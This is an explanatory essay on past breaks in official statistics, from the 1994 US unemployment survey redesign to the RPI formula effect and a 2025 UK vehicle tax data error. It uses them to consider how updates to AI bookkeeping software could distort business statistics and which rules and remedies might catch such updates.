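The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. In January 1994, BLS and the Census Bureau replaced the survey's mostly paper forms with computers and rewrote its questions, last thoroughly revised in 1967. Under the old rules, interviewers asked people who looked like homemakers whether they had spent most of the week "keeping house or something else", so they could easily miss a part-time job.

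To measure the effect in advance, BLS had a separate sample of 12,000 households answer the new questionnaire from July 1992 to December 1993, while the main sample continued with the old one. Unemployment was higher in the new survey. BLS concluded in early 1994 that the new method would add about 0.45 percentage points to the unemployment rate, or 0.56 points after allowing for updated population figures and other differences in design.

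The agencies then swapped the questionnaires. From January to May 1994, the parallel households answered the old questions and the main sample answered the new ones. If the new questions really added half a point, the parallel survey should now have shown less unemployment than the main survey, but it still showed more. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, used the swap to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of being in the parallel survey. Their estimates imply these differences:

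| Period | Main survey | Parallel survey | Parallel rate minus main rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to December 1993 | Old method | New method | 0.41 + 0.08 = 0.49 points |
| January to May 1994 | New method | Old method | 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33 points |

The parallel survey added 0.41 points regardless of which questions interviewers asked. The new method added only 0.08 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so its true effect could have been zero. A separate estimate from payroll data and unemployment insurance claims was also about 0.08 points.

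Polivka and Miller suggest several reasons why the parallel survey found more unemployment. It had its own supervisors and a different sample design. Each interviewer had fewer households, and so more time to follow up with people who did not respond at first. Interviewers and respondents may also have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment (a Hawthorne effect).

A trial of AI bookkeeping could go wrong in the same way. If a software company recruited firms for one, their accountants might check the AI's suggestions more carefully than usual, and the trial would understate the errors that reach official statistics.

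The redesign did change many figures beneath the headline rate, which an analyst who checked only that rate would have missed. The proportion of unemployed people who had been out of work for at least 15 weeks rose by 17%, and the proportion of workers with part-time jobs rose by 10%. The measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or older rose by 69%. The number of "discouraged workers", who want a job but have given up looking, halved because the definition became stricter.

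Some of the changes were clear improvements. Interviewers used to ask about people's work afresh each month. In a 1991 test, 39% of respondents appeared to change their detailed occupation from one month to the next. When interviewers instead read back the previous answer and asked whether it still applied, the figure fell to 7%. The true rate was between 5.9% and 7.4%. Bookkeeping software that stores a firm's earlier classification of a supplier could remove false changes in the same way.

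BLS did not revise the official series. Polivka and Miller instead published adjustment factors that researchers can apply to the figures from before 1994.

The Census Bureau plans another major change to the survey, letting people answer online, and hopes to phase this in during 2027 and 2028, according to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) proposes a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. With two months of data, BLS could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate, three times the effect that Polivka and Miller found for the 1994 redesign.

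BLS writes that the parallel survey of the 1990s helped reassure users that later changes in the figures were economic. The survey's first results had suggested the opposite, and they were corrected only after the swap. The new plan provides separate interviewers and supervisors so that testing does not take staff from the main survey. This is sensible, but separate staff were also among the suspected causes of the earlier distortion, and the plan never returns the parallel households to the old method.

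### Clothing prices and the formula effect

In early 2010, ONS changed how it collected clothing prices. Clothes are hard to track because shops replace them every season, and ONS often had no price for a garment it had chosen in January. It then picked a replacement and estimated the price change by a standard method, which made many price changes look alike. Under the new guidelines, price collectors could treat a garment with a slightly different style or fabric as the same product. ONS also collected more prices in January, including sale prices for products it was pricing for the first time.

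These changes gave ONS more real price comparisons, but they also widened the gap between Britain's two best-known measures of inflation, the Retail Prices Index (RPI) and the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). The two indices use many of the same prices but average them differently. For clothing, the RPI uses the Carli formula, which takes the ordinary average of the price ratios, while the CPI uses the Jevons formula, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root.

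Suppose two shirts cost £10 each in January. The table shows what each formula gives for three pairs of later prices.

| Later prices | Price ratios | Carli | Jevons |
|---|---|---|---|
| £11.00 and £9.09 | 1.10 and 0.909 | +0.5% | 0% |
| £12.50 and £8.00 | 1.25 and 0.80 | +2.5% | 0% |
| £20.00 and £5.00 | 2.00 and 0.50 | +25% | 0% |

The Carli index is never lower than the Jevons index for the same prices (ONS, 2018), and the gap between them grows as the price changes vary more. Statisticians call this gap the formula effect.

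Carli has some intuitive appeal because, in the last row, a customer who buys one of each shirt pays £25 instead of £20, a 25% rise. But if both prices then return to £10, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and Carli gives another 25% rise. Linking the two periods would show prices up by 56%, even though both shirts cost the same as at the start.

ONS (2012) traced the wider gap to more varied price changes. For women's dresses, the average price ratio rose from 1.02 in 2002–2009 to 1.29 in 2010–2011. The lower quartile hardly moved, but the upper quartile rose from 1.08 to 1.43. Sale prices may be part of the reason, since a dress that costs £20 in the January sale and £40 in March has a ratio of 2. The average ratio for double wardrobes, which the new guidelines did not affect, was almost unchanged.

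The formula effect, which is the gap between RPI and CPI inflation caused by their different formulas, grew from about 0.5 percentage points of annual inflation to about 1.0 for the whole index. In 2011, clothing and footwear prices rose by an average of 11.5% in the RPI and 2.3% in the CPI. The UK Statistics Authority's *RPI and CPI a tale of two formulae* (2017) shows that, based on the same price data, garment prices rose by 80% in the RPI and 15% in the CPI between January 2010 and summer 2016.

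By August 2010, the economics blog Money Moves Markets had linked the wider gap to the decision to use more price quotes. ONS began its research late that year. The Royal Statistical Society's *The Retail Prices Index (RPI)* calls the effect "unforeseen", though ONS could have anticipated it by testing both formulas on a trial set of the new prices.

The repair has taken far longer and is not due until 2030, 20 years after the change in price collection. In 2013, the National Statistician, the UK's most senior official statistician, concluded that the RPI's formula did not meet international standards but recommended keeping it. The index lost its "National Statistic" status that year. Index-linked government bonds, rail fares and student loan interest all depended on the RPI, so changing the formula would have cost some people money. The government has agreed to bring the methods and data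 of CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs, into the RPI in February 2030, as Phillips reports in *RPI to be reformed in 2030, but no compensation for gilt holders*. It refused an earlier date to protect bondholders.

In *Consumer Price indices in the UK* (2016), a paper published by the UK Statistics Authority, Courtney disputes that the RPI is the faulty index and argues that most of the gap between the RPI and the CPI arises because the CPI understates inflation.

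Better source data can make a published figure less accurate if a later step in the calculation depends on features of the old data. Firms' records pass through many such steps, including automatic editing rules and the non-detection multipliers used to estimate tax gaps. More accurate records could therefore distort a statistic until the agency updates those steps.

### The passenger survey's move to tablets

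ONS interviews travellers for the International Passenger Survey to estimate how many people visit Britain, how many residents travel abroad and how much they spend. Its interviewers switched from paper forms to tablets during 2017 and 2018 (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024, *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection*).

ONS thought the tablets might cause a break in the data and planned to adjust the new figures if they departed from historical trends. In July 2018, ONS reported that it had not yet found a need for interim adjustments and would check each new month of data. It was also dealing with an imbalance in the survey's estimates, which made it harder to tell whether the tablets had caused any change.

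The Office for Statistics Regulation (2018), which monitors official statistics in the UK, found that ONS had published data with notable changes in the time series but limited explanation, which "undermined confidence in the data". By then, ONS had published better information and planned to give fuller details once it had 12 months of tablet data. Revisions came in May 2020, according to VisitBritain's *International Passenger Survey (IPS)* (2020), more than two years after the first tablet interviews.

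Smith and colleagues estimated the breaks with state-space models, which divide a series into components that can change over time. In a simple version, the model for each month is:

published figure = trend + seasonal pattern + b·x + random error

Here x is the share of interviews conducted on tablets, and b is the effect of a complete switch to them. If x jumps from 0 to 1 in a known month, the model estimates b from any jump in the figures that the trend and the season do not explain. But if a new airline route or a fall in the pound changed travel in the same month, the estimate could include that change too. Waiting for a longer series helps to distinguish a lasting shift from a temporary one, but users need figures sooner.

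The survey has since changed again. For 2024, ONS combined data from the survey's old and new designs, and it labels the results "official statistics in development".

### The faulty vehicle tax data

An error in supplied data affected ONS's April 2025 inflation figures. ONS uses Department for Transport data on licensed vehicles to measure the cost of vehicle tax. According to ONS's correction notice, the April data overstated the number of vehicles subject to first-year tax rates.

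The error was in the number of vehicles counted in each category, so it could affect the average tax even though the tax rates were right. Suppose 10 of 100 cars are new and pay £600 each, while the other 90 pay £200. The average is £240. If the data wrongly count 15 of the 100 cars as new, the average becomes £260, about 8% higher, although no driver pays more.

The error raised annual CPI inflation from 3.402% to 3.528%, according to ONS (2025). After rounding, the published rate was 3.5% instead of 3.4%. The error might have been hard to notice because the tax really had gone up that month. Some first-year rates for petrol and diesel cars had doubled, and electric cars had become taxable. Overall inflation had also risen sharply from 2.6% in March, mostly for reasons other than the error.

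ONS published the figures on 21 May and announced the error on 5 June. In line with its revisions policy, it did not amend them, but it used corrected data from May onwards. Inflation for May was 3.4%, so the published series shows a fall from April that disappears if April is corrected. If statisticians used the uncorrected April index to calculate annual inflation for April 2026, the result would be about 0.1 percentage points too low.

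ONS said it was reviewing its checks on data from outside suppliers (MNI, *UK DATA*, 2025). It was already facing criticism over unreliable labour market figures (Reuters, *UK car tax error overstated inflation by 10 basis points, ONS says*, 2025).

Of these cases, the vehicle tax error is the most like a fault in bookkeeping software, because it began outside ONS and ONS had not changed its own method. It was much easier to fix, though, because one government department had supplied the data and could correct it. If a bookkeeping product misfiled purchases, ONS would have to work out which firms used it, when the fault began and what those firms would have reported in surveys without it.

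### Sudden and gradual breaks

The cases differ in whether the agency planned the change, when it happened and what the agency could compare the new figures with.

| Case | Planned? | When it took effect | Comparison | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment survey | Yes | January 1994 | Two samples that swapped methods | Adjustment factors, but no revision |
| UK clothing prices | Yes | Early 2010 | Two formulas using the same prices | Due in February 2030 |
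| Passenger survey | Yes | During 2017 and 2018 | Data before and after the switch | Revisions in May 2020 |
| Vehicle tax data | No | April 2025 | Faulty and corrected data | Correct data from May, April unchanged |

Breaks were easier to find when the date of the change was known, but their size could still be hard to estimate. HMRC, for example, knows that its small-company tax gap series has a break in 2019–20, but it cannot yet separate the effect of better auditing from that of worse compliance.

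Businesses start using AI bookkeeping at different times, so its effect could build up over several years and change the trend in a series instead of causing a jump.

A gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden one of the same total size. Suppose a series normally grows by 2% a year, with random variation that has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and AI bookkeeping eventually raises its level by 3%, a deliberately large figure. If all firms switched in one year, growth that year would be about 5%, three standard deviations above normal. If they switched evenly over five years, growth would average about 2.6% a year. The standard deviation of a five-year average is about 0.45 points, so this would be only 1.3 standard deviations above normal.

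In general, if the total effect is J, the standard deviation of annual growth is σ and adoption takes k years, the signal is:

J / (σ√k)

Spreading the same effect over four years halves the signal. Even this estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows the normal growth rate and exactly when adoption began.

If x, the share of firms that use AI, rises steadily for five years, b·x in the passenger survey model is a straight line. The model then cannot distinguish a growing measurement error from a real increase in the trend. To separate the two, an agency would need to know how adoption differed between industries or firms, or at least when it sped up and slowed down.

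Software updates would add sudden jumps to the gradual change in the figures. If a product handled a fifth of all spending and an update moved 2% of its customers' spending into another category, the national total for that category would rise by an amount equal to 0.4% of all spending. If several companies updated their software in the same year, the effects could add up or partly cancel out.

Some survey errors grow slowly. In the Current Population Survey, measured unemployment depends partly on how many times a household has already been interviewed, which researchers call rotation group bias. The Daily Princetonian (2014) reports that Krueger, Mas and Niu found this bias had more than doubled since 1994, which they linked to rising nonresponse. Researchers had studied the bias since 1975, yet this finding came 20 years after the survey's 1994 redesign. Knowing the date of the redesign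 and running a parallel survey could not reveal a problem that grew afterwards.

### Whether slow change leaves time to adjust

Policymakers are less likely to make a serious mistake if AI bookkeeping distorts growth by 0.1 percentage points a year than if the whole effect arrives in one quarter. Unlike the vehicle tax error, which gave ONS no warning, slow change also gives a statistical agency time to add questions about software to its surveys, check ledgers and revise earlier years as it learns more.

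Gradual adoption also creates something like a parallel run, because some firms use AI while others don't. Suppose recorded equipment rises from 8% to 10% of purchases among firms that switch to AI, and from 8% to 9% among firms that don't. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the software accounts for one percentage point of the rise among firms that switched. Because firms switch in different years, an agency could repeat the comparison many times. It could also check whether the equipment share had moved similarly in both groups before the switch. If it had, the result would be more credible.

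That assumption could easily fail. A firm may adopt new software because it is growing and buying equipment, and the agency would then mistake real investment for an effect of the AI. The parallel survey of the 1990s shows that even two random samples can differ for reasons unrelated to the method, so an agency should not rely heavily on a comparison of firms that choose their own software.

The extra time from a slow change helps the agency correct its data only if it records which software each firm uses and when it changes. Otherwise, the agency just collects misleading data for longer. Even a problem the agency understands can be hard to correct. ONS understood the formula effect in the RPI by 2012, but people with contracts linked to the index had come to depend on it.

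Comparisons will also become harder as more firms adopt AI. In Britain, HMRC could use the staggered start of Making Tax Digital. In the year from April 2027, the rules will cover people with gross incomes just above £30,000 but not those just below, so HMRC could compare changes in the two groups' reported expenses. This would measure the effect of digital record-keeping as a whole, unless HMRC also asked who used AI to sort their transactions.

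## What the quality rules of statistical agencies cover

Statistical agencies have written quality rules, some of which cover data supplied by other organisations. One example can test whether these rules would lead anyone to check for the effects of AI bookkeeping.

Suppose a software company updates the model that sorts expenses for 200,000 small British firms, each of which spends £40,000 a year on purchases, or £8 billion in total. The update raises the share of this spending recorded as equipment from 10% to 12%, although the firms buy the same things as before. Recorded spending on equipment rises by a fifth, or £160 million a year. That is only about 0.005% of UK GDP, too little to notice in the headline figure. But it could distort the figures for an industry in which the software is popular, and it could matter for GDP if several large vendors made similar updates.

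### Accuracy, comparability and source data

The European Statistics Code of Practice has 16 principles on how EU statistical offices are organised, how they work and what they publish. The offices should produce figures that are accurate and comparable over a reasonable period, and regularly check their source data. They should also make agreements with the bodies that hold administrative data and cooperate with them on quality. In the example, that body is the tax authority, not the software company.

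International Monetary Fund staff use the Data Quality Assessment Framework to review countries' statistics. It covers integrity, sound methods, accuracy and reliability, usefulness, and accessibility. Under the framework, agencies should routinely check their source data for errors and keep each series consistent over time, or at least make it possible to reconcile the old figures with the new.

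British rules are more specific. The current edition of the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) has ten standards, each with a list of required practices. Producers of official statistics must monitor their data sources for changes and possible bias, and explain any problems to users. Where possible, they must also quantify statistical error, including bias, and use data that are consistent over time. According to the regulator's *Summary of key changes*, the new edition emphasizes the quality of the data that go into a statistic as well as the quality of the statistic itself.

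This code requires ONS to monitor its sources, so ONS would be responsible for noticing the software update. HMRC would have the same duty for its tax gap estimates, but the software company would have none. The code also requires producers to warn users of planned changes to methods and sources, and to provide a consistent back series where possible. ONS can give this warning when it introduces a new survey, but not when a software update happens without its knowledge.

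### The toolkit for administrative data

The British rules that cover the earliest stages of data production grew out of a failure in crime statistics. In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority removed the "National Statistics" label from police-recorded crime figures for England and Wales, after evidence accumulated that police officers were failing to record some crimes and misclassifying others. The figures remained official statistics, but the Authority no longer certified that they met its code. Later that year, the police inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them.

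The errors arose in police stations, not in the statisticians' calculations. Officers decided whether an incident was a crime and which one, and performance targets could influence those decisions. ONS could compare the figures with an independent household survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, and it had already reported in 2013 that recorded crime was falling faster than the survey suggested. There is no such check on firms' expense categories, because firms usually answer business surveys from the same books.

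The UK Statistics Authority published a draft standard for administrative data in July 2014 and the final version in January 2015, according to its *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015). Assessors apply the standard with the Authority's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015), which the regulator last updated in May 2026. The toolkit has four practice areas and four levels of assurance, from A0 (none), which breaches the code, to A3 (comprehensive). The table gives examples of what a statistics producer might do at A1, the lowest acceptable level, and at A3.

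| Practice area | Basic assurance (A1) | Comprehensive assurance (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| How the data are collected | Outline the process and its effect on accuracy | Describe in detail the sources of bias and the problems with individual items |
| Communication with suppliers | Agree on the timing and format of data, and report errors back | Sign a written agreement, use a change management process and stay in regular contact |
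| Suppliers' own checks | Describe them briefly | Review quality reports and the findings of audits |
| The producer's checks | Check the data regularly and describe their limitations | Publish quality measures and compare the data with other sources |

The right level of assurance depends on the risk of poor data and the public interest in the statistic. The UK Statistics Authority considers the risk high when there are many data collectors and intermediaries, complex processes and little independent verification. Bookkeeping that involves nearly 3,000 software providers fits that description well. GDP is in the top category for public interest because it moves financial markets. A statistic with both high risk and high public interest requires level A3.

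A producer could, however, argue for a lower level. The risk counts as medium if safeguards reduce it, and producers may also consider whether they combine the data with a survey, as ONS does with VAT returns. Medium risk and high public interest require A2 or A3. The Department for Work and Pensions gave its data these ratings in its *Universal Credit statistics quality assurance of administrative data report* and took A2 as its minimum. The choice between A2 and A3 matters here because only the examples for A3 include a change management process. Assessors can overrule a producer that has set the level too low.

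Even at A3, ONS might follow the toolkit without contacting the software company. ONS gets its VAT data from HMRC, so it would ask HMRC what checks it runs, and HMRC does not see how the software sorts transactions. The UK Statistics Authority does tell producers to investigate the circumstances in which the data arise, which could reasonably include firms' bookkeeping software. But a producer could comply by describing the software in general terms, without finding out what each update changes.

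The toolkit also covers only administrative data, so it does not apply to the Annual Purchases Survey. The general code still applies to the survey, but the code does not include the detailed instructions on examining suppliers.

The toolkit warns about targets that distort how people record data, a concern from the police figures that also applies to software. A software company might judge a new model by how rarely customers change its suggestions. Customers would make fewer changes if the suggestions became more accurate, but also if they stopped checking them.

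### Rules for an agency's own algorithms

Agencies have separate guidance for models that they run themselves. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) coordinated the best-known example, the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms, which Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) present. It has five dimensions:

- **Explainability:** people can understand how the input leads to the result, for example which words on a bank line make the model choose "equipment".
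- **Accuracy:** the results are close to the truth.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, program and computing environment give the same result again.
- **Timeliness:** the agency can develop and run the model quickly enough.
- **Cost effectiveness:** the results justify the expense.

UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022) distinguishes the accuracy of individual records from that of the distribution of values and that of the final estimate, and statisticians may need different measures for each. A test score is valid only for new data that resemble the test data, so the agency must keep monitoring the model. UNECE recommends using a "golden data set" of hand-coded records, believed to be free of errors, to compare a model with human coders or an older system.

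Saidani and Dumpert, in *Quality dimensions of machine learning in official statistics*, add robustness, which means that results stay stable when conditions change slightly. They expect drift to become a problem for almost any model an agency uses for several years. Ideally, an agency would test whether published totals stay stable, but Saidani and Dumpert consider this very difficult because so many processing steps lie between the model and the totals. They suggest instead testing how well the model's accuracy holds up in simulated bad conditions. Dumpert (2025) reports in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* that Germany has made all six dimensions binding for its official statistics.

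The framework covers the agency's own processes, but ONS does not run the model in the example. If it did, staff following these rules would probably catch the change. They would have archived the old version and could run both versions on the golden data set before the switch. They would see the equipment share rise from 10% to 12% and could check which figure was closer to the truth. If the update had corrected an old error, they would adopt it and revise the earlier figures.

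The newer UNECE framework on responsible AI has the same limit, since it is written for organisations that use AI to produce official statistics. It offers principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples (summarised in The Living Library's *Responsible AI for official statistics framework*). *Navigating Responsible AI* (Sarakinos, 2024) describes how such principles can be applied at Statistics Canada, where a new office reviews AI systems, with scorecards and a register of the systems in use. The register would list the agency's own models, not those in the software of the firms it surveys.

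### Whether AI needs new rules

Statisticians disagree about how much of this guidance is necessary. Dumpert, of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, identifies six ethical risks of machine learning in official statistics: incorrect figures, profiling of citizens, handing responsibility to an algorithm, data leaks, amplified bias and environmental damage. He concludes that Germany does not need a separate ethical framework because existing law and quality rules already deal with all of these except environmental damage, which lacks clear rules. For example, an office that must publish accurate statistics has to check its results whether a clerk or a model coded the records.

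UNECE, Statistics Canada and the UK Statistics Authority have nevertheless written separate guidance on the ethics of machine learning. Dumpert also argues, in his paper with Saidani, that the European Code is not specific enough for machine learning. Its principles on statistical processes are too abstract, and its principles on outputs concern published figures, whereas agencies mostly use machine learning for intermediate steps. He thinks agencies need detailed technical guidance on how to meet their existing duties, but no new ethical duties.

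Researchers also disagree about what the technical guidance should contain. In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Schenk and Kern (2024) argue that fairness should be a separate quality dimension. Saidani and Dumpert treat it as relevant to all the other dimensions, and suggest checking whether a model systematically overstates or understates totals for particular groups. Either approach would be useful for business data, where the groups could be industries or small firms.

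Dumpert points out that in law the statistical office always acts, never the algorithm, so the office stays responsible. His argument is strong for models that an agency runs, because the responsible office can also inspect the model, but it does not carry over to a vendor's model. With bookkeeping software, the person legally responsible for the tax return is the designer who clicked "accept", who has no duty to the statistics and sees only one firm's books.

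### Who could demand evidence about the update

British law goes further than the quality codes. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* requires public authorities to take into account the UK Statistics Authority's code on changes to data systems when they change how they collect or organise information. HMRC would therefore have to consider the effect on statistics if it changed its own expense categories. For private companies, the code is only an example of good practice, according to the Authority's *Statistics Statement of Principles and Code of Practice on changes to data systems*.

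The code also covers unintended changes and errors that a supplier discovers in its data. If these lead the supplier to change how it collects or processes the data, it should tell the Authority as early as possible. In the example, HMRC would first have to discover that the software had changed.

Part 1 of the Act gives a stronger power to the Authority, whose legal name is the Statistics Board. The Board can send a business a written notice requiring it to disclose information it holds that the Board needs for its work. The notice can also require the business to consult the Board before changing how it collects, organises, stores or retrieves that information. A model that sorts transactions arguably organises information, so a notice might cover updates to the model.

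The power does not cover small and micro businesses, which rules out most of the 200,000 firms and the smaller software companies. A company need not comply if doing so would break data protection law. The Board can demand information that the company holds, such as the results of its own comparison of the old and new models, but the Act does not clearly allow the Board to order a new test. The company can also still make the change. The Authority promises to use compulsion only as a last resort, and there seems to be no published case of it sending such a notice to a bookkeeping company.

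The table applies each set of rules to the update.

| Rules | Who would have to notice | Evidence the agency could demand |
|---|---|---|
| European Code and IMF framework | The statistical agency | None from the vendor; the tax authority should cooperate |
| UK Code of Practice | ONS, or HMRC for the tax gap | None from the vendor |
| Administrative data toolkit | ONS, through its contacts with HMRC | HMRC's checks, quality reports and audit findings |
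| Code on changes to data systems | HMRC, mainly for its own changes | Early notice from HMRC |
| UNECE frameworks | Nobody, because the agency does not run the model | None |
| Legal notice under the 2007 Act | The vendor, if the notice covers updates | Information the vendor holds, and consultation before changes |

Without a legal notice, the company does not have to tell the agencies that it has updated the model. The agencies are responsible for detecting the change, but they cannot see the model. The regulator could fault ONS for poor monitoring, but that would not give ONS the missing information.

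### Software names and versions on returns

The cheapest remedy would be to record which software sorted each firm's transactions. HMRC already has part of this information, because programs that connect to its Making Tax Digital systems must send their name and version number with each submission, as part of the data HMRC uses to detect fraud. In Norway, the standard audit file that firms export from their accounting software for the tax authority also has fields for the software's name and version.

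These details may not identify the program that sorted the transactions. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also replace the model without changing the version number that HMRC sees. The return would therefore also have to name the bookkeeping product and the version of its sorting model. ONS could ask for the same details in its surveys.

With this information, an agency could find large changes quickly. If the share of spending in one category varies between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 200,000 firms using the same software has a standard error of less than 0.05 points. A jump from 10% to 12% just after an update would then be obvious. Comparing these firms with users of other products would help to rule out seasonal or economic causes. Without the software's name, the same jump would be averaged into the figures for all firms.

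Firms would have almost no extra work if the software filled in the fields automatically. The information would be less reliable if people entered it themselves, since many owners would not know which model their software uses. HMRC would also need to share the data with ONS and might have to explain to firms why it was using fraud-prevention data for statistics.

### Notice of model updates

An agency that knew the version could tell that something had changed, but it would need advance notice to prepare. New Zealand's *Data and Statistics Act 2022* comes close to requiring such notice. Public agencies there must consult the Government Statistician before changing their data collections in ways that could affect official statistics, but the Act does not extend this duty to software companies.

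A similar duty for every bookkeeping update would produce many notices, most about changes that do not affect any category. A sensible rule might apply only to products with many users, and only to updates that move more than, say, half a percent of spending between categories. To check this, the company would have to compare versions before release, which careful developers should do anyway. Small companies could be exempt, but agencies would then miss a change shared by many small products that use the same language model. If the supplier changed the model without warning, the bookkeeping company might also not know in time to notify the agency.

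Under the existing British code, a supplier that has to act quickly, for example to fix a security problem, should contact the Authority as soon as it knows it needs to make the change, but it does not need permission. This is a reasonable answer if software companies object that notices would delay corrections.

They could also ask why AI should face a rule that has never applied to people, since accountancy firms don't have to notify ONS when they retrain staff. One answer is that retraining affects one firm's clients, whereas a model update can change the books of 200,000 firms overnight. By that reasoning, the duty should depend on the number of users and also cover large products that sort transactions by fixed rules instead of AI.

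### A fixed set of test transactions

An agency could also measure the effect of updates to bookkeeping software by running the same test transactions through each product and each new version. This would extend the golden data set, which agencies use for their own models, to models they do not own. No statistical agency appears to do this.

An agency can compare versions more precisely by testing them on the same transactions. Suppose an update moves 3% of purchases from running costs to equipment and 1% the other way, a net change of two percentage points. The standard error of that change is about 0.20 points if the agency tests both versions on the same 10,000 purchases, and about 0.44 points if it tests each version on a different random sample of 10,000. The test should also report the change in pounds and include enough large purchases.

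The results would still differ from those in real firms. Commercial software learns from a firm's past entries, so each test company would need a realistic history. In real firms, owners also correct some of the software's suggestions. The test set would become outdated as new suppliers and products appeared, so the agency would have to replace part of it regularly while keeping enough old transactions to compare versions.

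Vendors might also tune their models to the test. If the agency published the test transactions, a model could score perfectly on them without sorting other purchases any better. The agency could keep the transactions secret and run the tests through ordinary customer accounts, but doing this for many products would take staff and money. Testing only the most widely used products would cost less.

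Vendors may also want secrecy, so that competitors can't see their error rates or know when they change models. However, the agency would not need a model's code or training data, because it could calculate the effect on totals from the categories the model assigns. The results could also stay confidential. In its statement on data access, the UK Statistics Authority already accepts that it may have to withhold details whose publication would significantly damage a supplier's market position. But outsiders would then have to trust the agency's account of how much the software had affected a statistic.

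All these measures depend on companies that gain little from better official statistics. Guidance from Best Practice and Impact, which advises British government analysts, recommends that agencies consider suppliers' workload, because suppliers' priority is to run their own operations smoothly. The UK Code likewise requires the burden on data providers to be proportionate to the expected benefit. A single update that changes GDP by 0.005% would hardly justify a costly new system. A shared test that could reveal several popular products moving in the same direction would be easier to justify. Vendors might also be more willing to take part if the agency told them which purchases their software had misfiled.

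### Published uncertainty

An agency could publish a range for the possible effect of AI bookkeeping even without full cooperation from vendors. The UK Code requires estimates of error where possible, and HMRC rates the uncertainty of its tax gap estimates. Suppose AI sorts 40% of small firms' spending, and tests of the main products suggest they overstate equipment's share of that spending by between zero and one percentage point. If the published share for all small firms is 10.0%, the true share would lie between 9.6% and 10.0%, leaving aside other errors. Rechecking a random sample of ledger entries could narrow the range.

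Such a range would show users that small changes may not be meaningful, but its reliability would depend on the assumptions behind it. The agency would need to know how much spending the AI sorts, which no official statistic seems to measure, and whether the tested products are typical. If it had to guess at both, it should say so and show how the range changes under different guesses.
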